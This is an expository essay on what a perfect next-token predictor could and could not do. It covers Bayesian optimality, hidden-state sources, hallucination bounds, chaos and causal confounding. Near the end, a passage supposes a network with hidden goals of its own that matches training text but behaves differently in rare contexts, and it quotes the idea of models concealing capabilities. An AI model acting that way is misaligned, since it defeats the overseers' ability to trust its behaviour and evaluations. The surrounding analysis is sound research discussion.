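Researchers can compute the perfect prediction for artificial text, though not for real text. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) generated sequences from 16 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of values, the first with two options and the second with eight. The two values change independently, each according to its own table of probabilities, and a secret code determines which symbol stands for which pair. Every sequence has new tables and a new code, so a network cannot memorise them. It can only learn the hidden structure that all sequences share,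 and must work out each sequence's tables and code from the symbols it has seen so far.

The best possible predictor knows how the sequences are generated but not the current sequence's tables or code, so it uses Bayes' rule to average over all the possibilities. Feder and Urbanke calculated its loss and compared it with the losses of trained transformers. The figures below give the extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens, relative to a predictor that knows the tables and the code.

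| Predictor | Extra loss in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Best possible (Bayesian, knows about the pairs) | 0.038 |
| Bayesian, but treats the 16 symbols as unrelated | 0.124 |
| Transformers with two layers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Transformers with eight layers and more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The small networks did about as well as a predictor that doesn't use the pairs. The larger ones came within 0.003 bits of the optimum, so they must have used the hidden structure somehow.

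Transformers can also match a Bayesian predictor's failures. In another experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a similar source with a fixed code, then scrambled the symbols without warning. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes the old code can never recover, however long the sequence, and they calculated from theory that its extra loss would approach 2.24 bits per token. The transformer's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.31 bits per token. A predictor is optimal for a particular source of text, so a perfect predictor of human writing could do just as badly on text from a source with a different structure.

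These networks had at most 26 million parameters and handled no more than 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also note that a matching loss does not prove that a network carries out the Bayesian calculation internally. Training does not always get this close, either. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found that a small transformer could infer which kind of rule produced a sequence almost perfectly, to within 0.01 bits. But when a task required it to reverse a permutation and then do modular arithmetic, it was right only 18.6% of the time, although a network trained only to reverse permutations was always right.

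### Could a model stop at the typical internet writer?

A sceptic might reply that a network could learn to write exactly like a typical person on the internet, after which more data and computation would not improve it.

An imitation can convince readers and still have a high loss. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* gives the example of a medical report that breaks off just before the patient's ammonia level, which might be "elevated" or "normal". Suppose that each word follows in half of all such reports. A model that chooses between them at random writes plausible reports and has a loss of 1 bit on this word. Suppose also that the symptoms earlier in the report divide the patients into two equal groups, and that ammonia is elevated in 90% of one group and 10% of the other. A model that can tell the groups apart has a loss of only 0.47 bits. Few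 readers of a single report would notice the difference, but it shows up reliably in the training loss over many reports. The model that chooses at random is therefore not at the minimum, and it could lower its loss by learning medicine.

A perfect predictor would also have to adapt to whatever distinguishes one writer from another. Yudkowsky points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that anything a person writes counts as human text, but a predictor has to give a high probability to the word that this particular person chose. A model of the typical writer gives Stockfish's moves, a doctor's findings and a teenager's jokes their average probabilities across all writers, so it has a higher loss than a model that adapts to each source.

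"Perfect imitation" could also mean that no judge, however knowledgeable and however many documents they saw, could tell the model's continuations from real ones in any context. This is equivalent to perfect prediction and reaches the minimum loss, because the model must give the true probabilities in every context, including those of the chess moves that follow Stockfish's opening and the ammonia levels that follow each set of symptoms.

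Training can stall. The loss of Feder and Urbanke's two-layer networks stayed close to that of a predictor that ignores the hidden structure, and a language model that is too small or is trained too little could get stuck at a similar level.

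## Does predicting people take more ability than being a person?

Someone making up a sentence can write whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to work out which sentence that will be. In the 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that the predictor has the harder task. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, but he uses the name for all models of this kind.) He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers. His critics mostly agree that such a model could surpass the writers, but they object to his stronger claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human.

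### Producing a word and predicting it

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone asks you to make up some words, and you say, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." This takes no skill, since any other nonsense would have done as well. A mind that has heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything you ever posted on social media, might give "mongo" a probability of 20%, for a loss of 2.3 bits. A predictor that knew only the word's pattern of consonants and vowels would face 231,525 possibilities and have a loss of about 17.8 bits. Yudkowsky adds that the first mind could play you very well, and that this would not mean it was only as intelligent as you.

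Even a perfect predictor might not be able to predict a nonsense word like "mongo". If nothing in the context helps predict which nonsense word comes next, the true probability of "mongo" is tiny, so the minimum loss on it is large. Reaching the minimum loss requires great insight into the writer only where the text contains clues to what the writer will do.

Mistakes are often predictable. Suppose a pupil has to add 47 and 38, and one in ten pupils with a similar record forgets to carry the one and writes 75. The pupil does one calculation, right or wrong, but a perfect predictor needs both answers and the probability of each, so it assigns 0.9 to 85 and 0.1 to 75. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess their mistakes and perform them on stage without being prone to them herself.

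In a comment, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that this exaggerates the difference. Kulveit divides errors into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to run the same faulty procedure, as with the forgotten carry, and the extra work is finding out which procedure the person uses. Predicting exactly which random errors someone will make would be like predicting lottery numbers.

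Writers also have more time than the predictor. Someone can spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in what Yudkowsky guesses is about 200 successive steps. A perfect predictor has unlimited computation, so the limit on steps only affects the bounded minimum. If a mathematician needed a week to find the next line of a proof, a network with a fixed number of steps might never predict it well, however long it trained. Training rewards any shortcut that finds the line faster, but one may not exist.

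Yudkowsky also contrasts prediction with a kind of training in which a network only has to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. For the lists of primes and hashes, that network could pick the primes or the password first and calculate the rest. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that a network which has to convincingly continue a text it is given has an even harder task than a predictor. If the line already begins with the product, a convincing continuation has to contain its factors. So producing text is easy in these examples only because the network can choose the primes or the password itself.

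### A source with two states

A person also has access to their own thoughts, while a predictor sees only the text. A very simple source of symbols shows what this difference can cost. The source has two hidden states, A and B:

- In state A it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance.
- In state B it either emits 1 and stays in B, or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal chance.

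A program that generates this sequence only has to store its current state, which takes one bit. A predictor receives the zeros and ones but not the states. After a 0 the source must be in A, but after a run of ones it could be in either state.

Let a_n be the probability that the source emits n ones after a zero and is then in A, and let b_n be the same for B. At the start a_0 = 1 and b_0 = 0, and each further 1 changes them as follows:

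a_(n+1) = a_n/2

b_(n+1) = a_n/2 + b_n/2

This gives a_n = 2^−n and b_n = n × 2^−n. After n ones, the source is therefore in B with probability n/(n + 1). State B emits a 0 half of the time, so the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is

n / (2(n + 1))

The chance is zero right after a 0, then rises to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Every count gives a different probability, so a perfect predictor has to keep counting without limit. *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (2014) proves that for all sources of this type, the number of steps since the last event is enough for optimal prediction. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that a predictive model of this particular source needs infinitely many states.

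This is normal for sources with hidden states. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain in *Divergent Predictive States* that even simple sources with a finite number of states typically require an optimal predictor to distinguish infinitely many situations. The mathematician David Blackwell discovered the underlying difficulty in the 1950s when he tried to calculate the entropy of such sources.

But long runs of ones are rare, and the probabilities soon become almost equal. The table shows how little a predictor loses by stopping the count early.

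| What the predictor keeps track of | Loss in bits per symbol | Distance from the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8113 | 0.1334 |
| Whether the last symbol was a 0 | 0.6887 | 0.0109 |
| The number of ones, up to 2 | 0.6800 | 0.0022 |
| The number of ones, up to 3 | 0.6784 | 0.0006 |
| The number of ones, without limit | 0.6779 | 0 |

Reaching the minimum exactly takes unlimited memory, but a counter that stops at 3 comes within a thousandth of a bit of it. An observer who could see the hidden state would have a loss of only 0.5 bits, and no amount of counting can lower the loss that far without seeing the state.

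The example proves that predicting can take more memory than producing, but not that it takes more intelligence, since the predictor only has to count and look up a fraction. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) shows how little the extra memory can have to do with intelligence. It compares the memory that the smallest predictor and the smallest generator need for sequences of two symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The difference is greatest when the symbols are almost independent, like tosses of a fair coin. The predictor then has to remember the last symbol even though it hardly affects the next one.

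To conclude that prediction takes intelligence and not just memory, we also have to assume that a human writer's hidden state includes knowledge and plans, and that inferring these from a text takes reasoning. Both assumptions are plausible for much of what people write, but they depend on facts about people rather than on the mathematics of hidden states.

### Belief states inside transformers

A perfect predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it gives to the hidden states. In the example above, the belief state after three ones is 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol contains these probabilities.

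Shai and colleagues' first source had three hidden states and three symbols. Each of its belief states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. Together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on the source's output and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this case) that each layer reads and adds to. They then used linear regression to find the combination of these numbers that best matched the correct belief states, and a plot of the result showed the same fractal.

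A flexible enough fit can find patterns in anything, so the paper reports several checks. A fit based on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the points collapse into the middle of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the match was better when the loss was lower.

The network needs this information even when it doesn't affect the prediction of the next symbol. Consider a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit, and an observer who starts watching at an unknown point. After either "01" or "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" alike would predict the next symbol equally well but could have a higher loss on the one after.

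Shai and colleagues tested this with a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal representations of them, while the differences between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. This time the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

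They did not test whether the network updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A low loss doesn't require this form of storage, because a hand-built transformer predicts the second source perfectly without it. The sources had at most five hidden states. For natural language, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could only store a compressed version.

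A transformer processes the whole context in parallel and can't simply revise its probabilities token by token. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of belief states, building up the correct state over several layers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that transformers save space by storing the probabilities for each part of a hidden state separately. If a hidden state had ten independent parts with three possibilities each, 30 probabilities would describe all 59,049 combinations.

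### When the author is another model

*Implications of predicting the next token*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, restates and extends Yudkowsky's argument. According to the post, predicting the exact next word is much harder than understanding a text. A reader who understands a scene perfectly may still not know which of several suitable words the author will choose. Knowing the layout of the author's keyboard even helps to predict a typing error. The internet also contains the output of many computer programs, so the author isn't always a person.

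Some of those programs are language models. Different models tend to represent things in similar ways, so a model in training could predict another model's text by relying on what it would write itself. The post argues that this gives the model an incentive to recognise such text and to develop a model of itself, and that the incentive grows with the share of machine-written text in the training data. The self-model would always be out of date, because the text comes from earlier models.

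Predicting a language model's text sometimes takes no more ability than writing it. If the whole context is visible and each token was drawn from the model's unchanged probabilities, a copy of the model predicts the text as well as any predictor can. Prediction becomes harder than writing if a web page leaves out the prompt or the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, just as human text almost always leaves out the author's thoughts.

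There is little direct evidence about self-models so far. In *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, Chopra (2026) had GPT-2, a model from 2019, begin continuing 12 news headlines, then had Qwen3, a newer base model, take over partway through. The headlines were from September 2026, so neither model could have memorised them. Chopra compared the combined text with what each model wrote by itself and concluded that Qwen3 contains a small model of GPT-2. Chopra describes the study as quick and exploratory. Any good predictor adapts to the style of the text before it, so a continuation similar to GPT-2's wouldn't show that Qwen3 uses knowledge of its own workings.

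Kulveit had made a related prediction in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. If a model comes up with a good explanation of a formula, and many people learn it from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs, the next round of training rewards the calculation that produced the explanation. The loss can therefore fall because the model's predictions improve or because the text becomes more like them. The minimum loss would then depend partly on what earlier models wrote.

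### Do people also face an unlimited task?

Kulveit's main objection to Yudkowsky is that human brains are predictors too. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and learns from its errors. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a very close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction. Perfectly predicting everything a person might see would be at least as hard as perfectly predicting text. To predict data from a particle collider, for example, a physicist needs a model of the collisions, the detectors and the computers that process their signals.

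So both tasks are unlimited in principle, and Kulveit thinks it makes no sense to call one of them harder. Comparing specific levels of performance doesn't settle which is harder either, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 can't predict what the eye will register well enough to live as a human. A machine can beat people at a particular task without being more intelligent overall. Even small language models are measurably better than people at guessing the next token, and a phone can easily store a 50,000-digit number that very few people could memorise.

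Kulveit concludes that one should ask what limits each system and how it uses its resources. GPT-4 had to model the writing of all humanity, a task that suits it better than it suits a single human mind, but it needed far more examples than a person to learn a pattern. A system with limited resources would also waste them by trying to predict made-up words or random errors. People can try to predict lottery numbers without being able to, and the ideal solution to a task is likewise a poor guide to what a real system will learn.

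Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to compare the two tasks at their limits. He meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the prediction task, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Kulveit agreed with the conclusion but still thought the argument for it was invalid.

The disagreement continued in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reviewer accused Yudkowsky of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. Another commenter defended the sentence by pointing out that almost any task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, has room for improvement beyond human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. Read this way, the claim is clearly true but much less specific to language models than the original wording suggests. It removes one reason to expect a ceiling on ability but doesn't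 imply any particular level of ability. The first reviewer also thought the question had little practical relevance by 2024, since developers were already training models on much more than human text.

### A minimum that is far away

Christiano agreed that a language model would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but doubted that the difficulty of the task matters much for models far from that limit. His analogy is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the games is unremarkable, because random play does just as well.

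A predictor that can't read the encrypted move has a loss of 1.58 bits on it, and one that can has no loss. No one knows of useful steps in between. But on ordinary text, a model can lower its loss gradually by learning spelling, then grammar, then medicine. A defender of Yudkowsky's post took its claim to be about whether the loss still falls when a human-level model becomes more capable. In the encrypted game, the loss stays flat until the model breaks the code, while on a large collection of medical records it probably keeps falling for a long way. How much of the remaining loss on human text can be reduced gradually, and how much only all at once, is an empirical question that the existence of a perfect predictor doesn't settle.

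Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that realistically sized networks, trained on a realistic amount of data, could ever predict nearly perfectly. The reply was that a model would not need to reverse hashes to be dangerous, and that nobody knew whether current methods could reach the level that matters. This is consistent with Christiano's point. Forecasts about real systems depend on which abilities models gain first, and models may gain these while their loss is still far above the minimum.

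Christiano also asked where a model's useful abilities come from. A model might develop its own ability to reason because that helps it predict what people will write, or it might reason well because it has learned to reproduce the steps of human reasoning. To test this, he proposed asking a model to predict how a news story turns out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human thought. He expected each method to be better in some respects, because a model also has a lot of tacit knowledge about news that people lack.

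At the minimum loss, the first explanation has to hold, because retracing human steps gives a perfect predictor little except some extra computation. But Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so how much each explanation applies to the systems that matter most would remain an open question. Kulveit guessed that GPT-4 was a mixture of the two. Where a model depends on copied reasoning, its abilities should be weakest on problems that nobody has reasoned through in writing.

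## What would a perfect predictor still be unable to do?

A perfect predictor with unlimited computation could factor large numbers and reverse hashes, but it would still face limits set by the world and by what the training loss measures. Language models' well-known tendency to invent facts would mostly disappear at the true minimum.

### Chance and chaos

If a story says that Anna drew a card from a shuffled pack, a perfect predictor has a loss of 5.7 bits on the name of the card, because nothing in the context reveals it.

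Chaos theory explains why predictions like working out the card by watching the shuffle closely soon fail, even for a very intelligent observer. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius R stand at the corners of a triangle, at least a distance L apart, and the ball bounces between them without friction.

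Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The paths hit a disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. The ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the difference doubles, and the two paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

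(2L/R) × d

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 5. An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough that one possible path might hit the middle of a disk while another misses it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the starting position much more precisely without making the velocity less certain, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces.

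Making the measurements five times as precise extends the prediction by only one bounce. A predictor of text can predict far fewer bounces than an observer with the best possible instruments. If the context gives the ball's position to the nearest millimetre, the uncertainty exceeds 2 cm after two bounces.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as another example. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations forecast the weather less accurately than historical averages for the place. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not. A perfect predictor could therefore say how often it rains in Oslo in early May, and write a convincing weather diary, without knowing whether it will rain there on a particular day next May. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also shift unpredictably.

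People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic dynamics at every scale from molecules to societies. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they leave open whether it amplifies uncertainty from the atomic scale up to behaviour. If it does, some of the entropy of human writing would remain even for an observer who could examine the writer's brain.

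An AI could sometimes achieve its goals despite chaos that it can't predict. Professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that people also live in a chaotic world and still manage to plan. It is sometimes possible to control a system without being able to predict it. For example, a fast vibration holds a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic. The post argues that the important question is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover, and that chaos theory doesn't answer it. This seems right about achieving goals, but it doesn't lower the minimum loss on a description of an uncontrolled pendulum.

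### Errors in the source and invented facts

A perfect predictor reproduces people's errors too, so it is calibrated to what they write rather than to the truth. If 70% of the documents that answer a health question repeat a myth, it gives the myth a probability of 0.7.

The same applies to skill. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* considers a model trained on every recorded chess game. The model would learn bad play as well as good, and would choose its openings to match the decade of the game. The records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, so the post concludes that most of what the model learns is useless for winning. This is a serious objection to training a model of limited size this way, but a perfect predictor has room for everything, including the strongest moves.

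*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contains none. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, that a model can't infer from patterns in the data.

Suppose a collection contains many statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that nothing else in the collection gives that birthday. About 20% of the birthday statements in future documents will therefore be new, by a method of estimation that goes back to Alan Turing. To be calibrated, a model has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen, but it can't determine which of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of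 that 20% goes to wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, W is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays W is 364. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02, so a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% gets at least 18% wrong.

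A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents anything, but it would predict text terribly. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on assumptions about how evenly the unseen facts are distributed, and that under the weaker set of assumptions, the bound no longer implies any errors once the training collection is large enough.

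A predictor at the true minimum would repeat falsehoods as often as the source of its training text does and add none, at least about facts that are already settled. If only one obituary in the world gives a woman's birthday, the true probability of the right date is still close to 1, because people who write down her birthday generally know it. The perfect predictor assigns the date this probability by definition, even though no one could have learned the date from the rest of the text. But even a perfect predictor has only probabilities for next month's football results, so a match report sampled from it would often give the wrong score.

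Unlimited computation would not be enough to produce a perfect predictor. Solomonoff induction applied to a finite set of documents would still have to guess any birthdays missing from them. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect that even an ideal superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the source exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

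### Prediction and the effects of actions

A few numbers show how misleading correct predictions can be when doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have the following outcomes:

| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, given the drug | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Severely ill, not given the drug | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill, given the drug | 100 | 5 (5%) |
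| Mildly ill, not given the drug | 400 | 40 (10%) |

The drug helps both groups. But in records that leave out how ill each patient was, 33% of the patients who received the drug died, compared with only 18% of the others. A perfect predictor of these records assigns exactly these probabilities to death. If every patient received the drug, 22.5% would die, compared with 30% if nobody did, so it would be wrong to conclude from the records that the drug is dangerous.

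More computation can't solve this. A second hospital could have the same records as the first even if all its patients were equally ill and the drug itself raised the death rate from 18% to 33%. A perfect predictor would give the same probabilities for both hospitals, although the right advice about the drug would be the opposite in the second.

A causal model describes how each variable in a system depends on the others. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for almost all causal models, a neural network can match the observed data perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when someone intervenes. The exceptions have measure zero, so a causal model chosen at random would almost certainly not be one of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates this result for observational data in general.

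But human writing contains much more than hospital records, including reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. If the training distribution includes trials of this drug, a perfect predictor assigns the right probabilities to their results, and a reader can learn the drug's effect from them. The limit matters for actions whose effects no text in the distribution reports or implies.

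A model can also learn from text how to experiment, and if it is able to run experiments, it can obtain evidence missing from that text. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network only to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented on systems of five variables. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the test, one variable influenced another that it had never influenced in the training recordings, and the network had to discover this link through its own experiments. It came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the expert's better than rules based on correlations did. A language model trained only on next-token prediction could also apply such strategies to new cases after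 seeing a few examples with explanations.

### Treating its own output as evidence

Acting on predictions creates a further difficulty. The DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the training data, an expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, but the data doesn't record what the expert knew.

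A perfect predictor of this data gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened a box, the predictor predicts the prize with certainty and is always right. If a program instead lets the predictor choose a box by sampling, the predictor processes its own random choice as it would the expert's and again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

To correct this, the model would have to treat its choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is. P(prize | box 1) is 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) is 1/2, where "do" means that something other than the expert's knowledge determined the choice. The mistake arises when the box's contents come from the real world. If the predictor also writes the contents, as part of a story, it makes no error, because the chosen box does contain the prize in stories of this kind.

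A second example shows how a model can fail to recover. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose machine 1 is the best, but the predictor samples machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 rather than machine 1 is the best to a third of what they were. But the predictor also treats its own choice as an expert's, which multiplies those odds by six. The net effect is to double the odds, so every loss makes the predictor more likely to play the wrong machine again. A model of this kind settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. A version that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the right machine by the end of all three runs.

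Ortega and colleagues stress that this bias persists no matter how powerful the model is or how much data it has, so it remains at the theoretical minimum of the loss. The bias is small when the context already reveals what the expert knew, for example when a label on the box states its contents.

Language models face the same problem when the writers of their training text knew something that the context leaves out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to discuss a research paper and generates "Maxwell" as a guess at the author's name. In the training text, people who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then predicts text as if the guess were correct.

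Douglas and colleagues also describe a related failure that can occur without hidden knowledge. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half of the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The predictor is trained on games by players who choose at random, and someone tries to get good play from it by asking it to continue a game that ended in a win. Two thirds of the random players who won began with a heart, because most of those who began with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. The predictor therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always chooses diamonds in the next two rounds, but its first choice reflects how the random players would have continued. It wins two thirds of its games, although it could win all of them by always choosing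 diamonds.

A larger model or more games of the same kind would not help, because the predictions are already correct. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions removes both problems in the limit. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond.

### Contexts outside the training text

The training loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each one occurs. A context that never occurs has no weight, so a model can reach the minimum whatever it predicts there.

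Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used an artificial language in which every text is a series of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained a small transformer on it until its loss on new texts was minimal. When they gave the model beginnings that the language doesn't allow, such as "abaa", it still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of cases on average. With additional training on such beginnings, they produced two more models, one taught to make the numbers equal and one taught not to. All three had the same minimal loss on ordinary texts but continued the disallowed beginnings very differently. How the first model continued them depended on the tendencies of the network and its training procedure.

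Almost any context can occur in real writing, because people make typing errors and paste in nonsense. At the exact minimum, a model must give the right probabilities even for a context that occurs once in a trillion tokens. But these are the probabilities of what people would write next, whether or not it is true. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, and a perfect predictor would probably make up names, as a human author would.

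A model that is only close to the minimum can still predict very badly in rare contexts. Suppose it gives the right token a probability of one in a million in a context that occurs once in a trillion tokens. Its loss there is about 20 bits, which adds only 0.00000000002 bits to the average. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. Even if a model's total divergence from an ideal in-context learner over a whole prompt is arbitrarily small, the model can fail to learn from the examples in sufficiently long prompts, because each particular prompt is so rare. For any model people could actually build, a very low loss is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in unusual situations.

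### Goals, memory and the power to act

A predictor at the minimum loss produces probabilities, which have no effect until a program draws tokens from them and someone reads the text or connects it to a browser or a bank account. It also remembers nothing from one conversation to the next unless a person or a program puts it into the context, because a base model's parameters don't change while people use it.

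Prediction does not require wanting anything. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes pretraining as "consequence-blind", because the next words come from an existing document regardless of what the model predicted. Suppose that in a collection of stories a blank page always follows the words "The end", while the text after "Meanwhile" is hard to predict. A model that tried to make its later predictions easier would write "The end" too often, but training doesn't encourage this. The model may still need to think ahead, for example to predict a move in a chess game. It also has to predict ambitious people, so it gives a high probability to actions meant to gain power for the character in the text, not for itself. According to the post, this reasoning partly fails once the training text includes the model's own output.

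Researchers disagree about what to call such a system when someone samples from it. One view is that it is a simulator: it produces characters with goals but has no goal itself, just as the laws of physics produce both people and rocks. A comment on the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes janus, the pseudonymous writer who proposed this view, as saying that GPT roleplays but is not a roleplayer. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt recommends dropping the word, partly because the model's behavior doesn't correspond to a single simulation of reality. He would instead ask what a predictor would predict for the next token.

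Douglas and colleagues' definition of an agent may be more useful in practice. They count anything that acts in the world, including a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves when someone plays those moves. An opponent would lose whether or not the system wanted to win. A model that predicts a swindler and has access to an email account also sends real emails. So sampling from a predictor of agents can produce an agent, though often a less capable one than the person it imitates, for the reasons that the boxes and the card game illustrate. The agent's goals depend on the context and would change with a different prompt.

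The minimum loss doesn't determine whether the network also has lasting goals of its own. A network that predicted text accurately in order to achieve something else would have the same loss as one with no goals. At the exact minimum, a network with goals would have to match human writing in every context with any probability of occurring, so its goals could hardly affect what it writes. A network merely close to the minimum could behave differently in rare contexts while barely increasing its loss, and after training, people may put it in such contexts all the time.

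## How could people get its abilities out, and what does training on rewards change?

A perfect predictor may be able to work out the right answer to a question and still write a wrong one, because it continues documents and many documents contain mistakes. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, describes much of text prediction as "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". The answer to a prompt therefore depends on whether the model can do the task and whether it treats the prompt as the start of a document in which someone does the task well.

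According to nostalgebraist, this distorts measurements. Tests that rely on prompts make any single model look less able than it is, but they exaggerate the gain from a small model to a large one, because the large one is also better at inferring what the tester wants. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 mostly by showing it 10 to 100 solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. So either GPT-3 could do much more than the test showed, or its extra size added very little. A method published in 2021, which trains the prompt itself instead of relying on a person's wording, made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. This suggests that poor prompts had hidden some of the GPT models' ability, though nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as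 large as GPT-3.

### Describing a better author

The easiest way to get a model's abilities out is to write a better prompt. Nostalgebraist summarises experiments by janus in which a clear description of a task worked as well as a series of solved examples. A single example could do worse than none, because the model sometimes treated the example's content as relevant to the next item.

A prompt can also describe a more skilled author. This works for chess games labelled as Stockfish against Stockfish, because such games exist and the label is usually true. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested a prompt that announces an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had proved this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers when the commenter wrote, but the commenter thought a model might still continue with a valid proof if one could plausibly appear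 on the internet someday.

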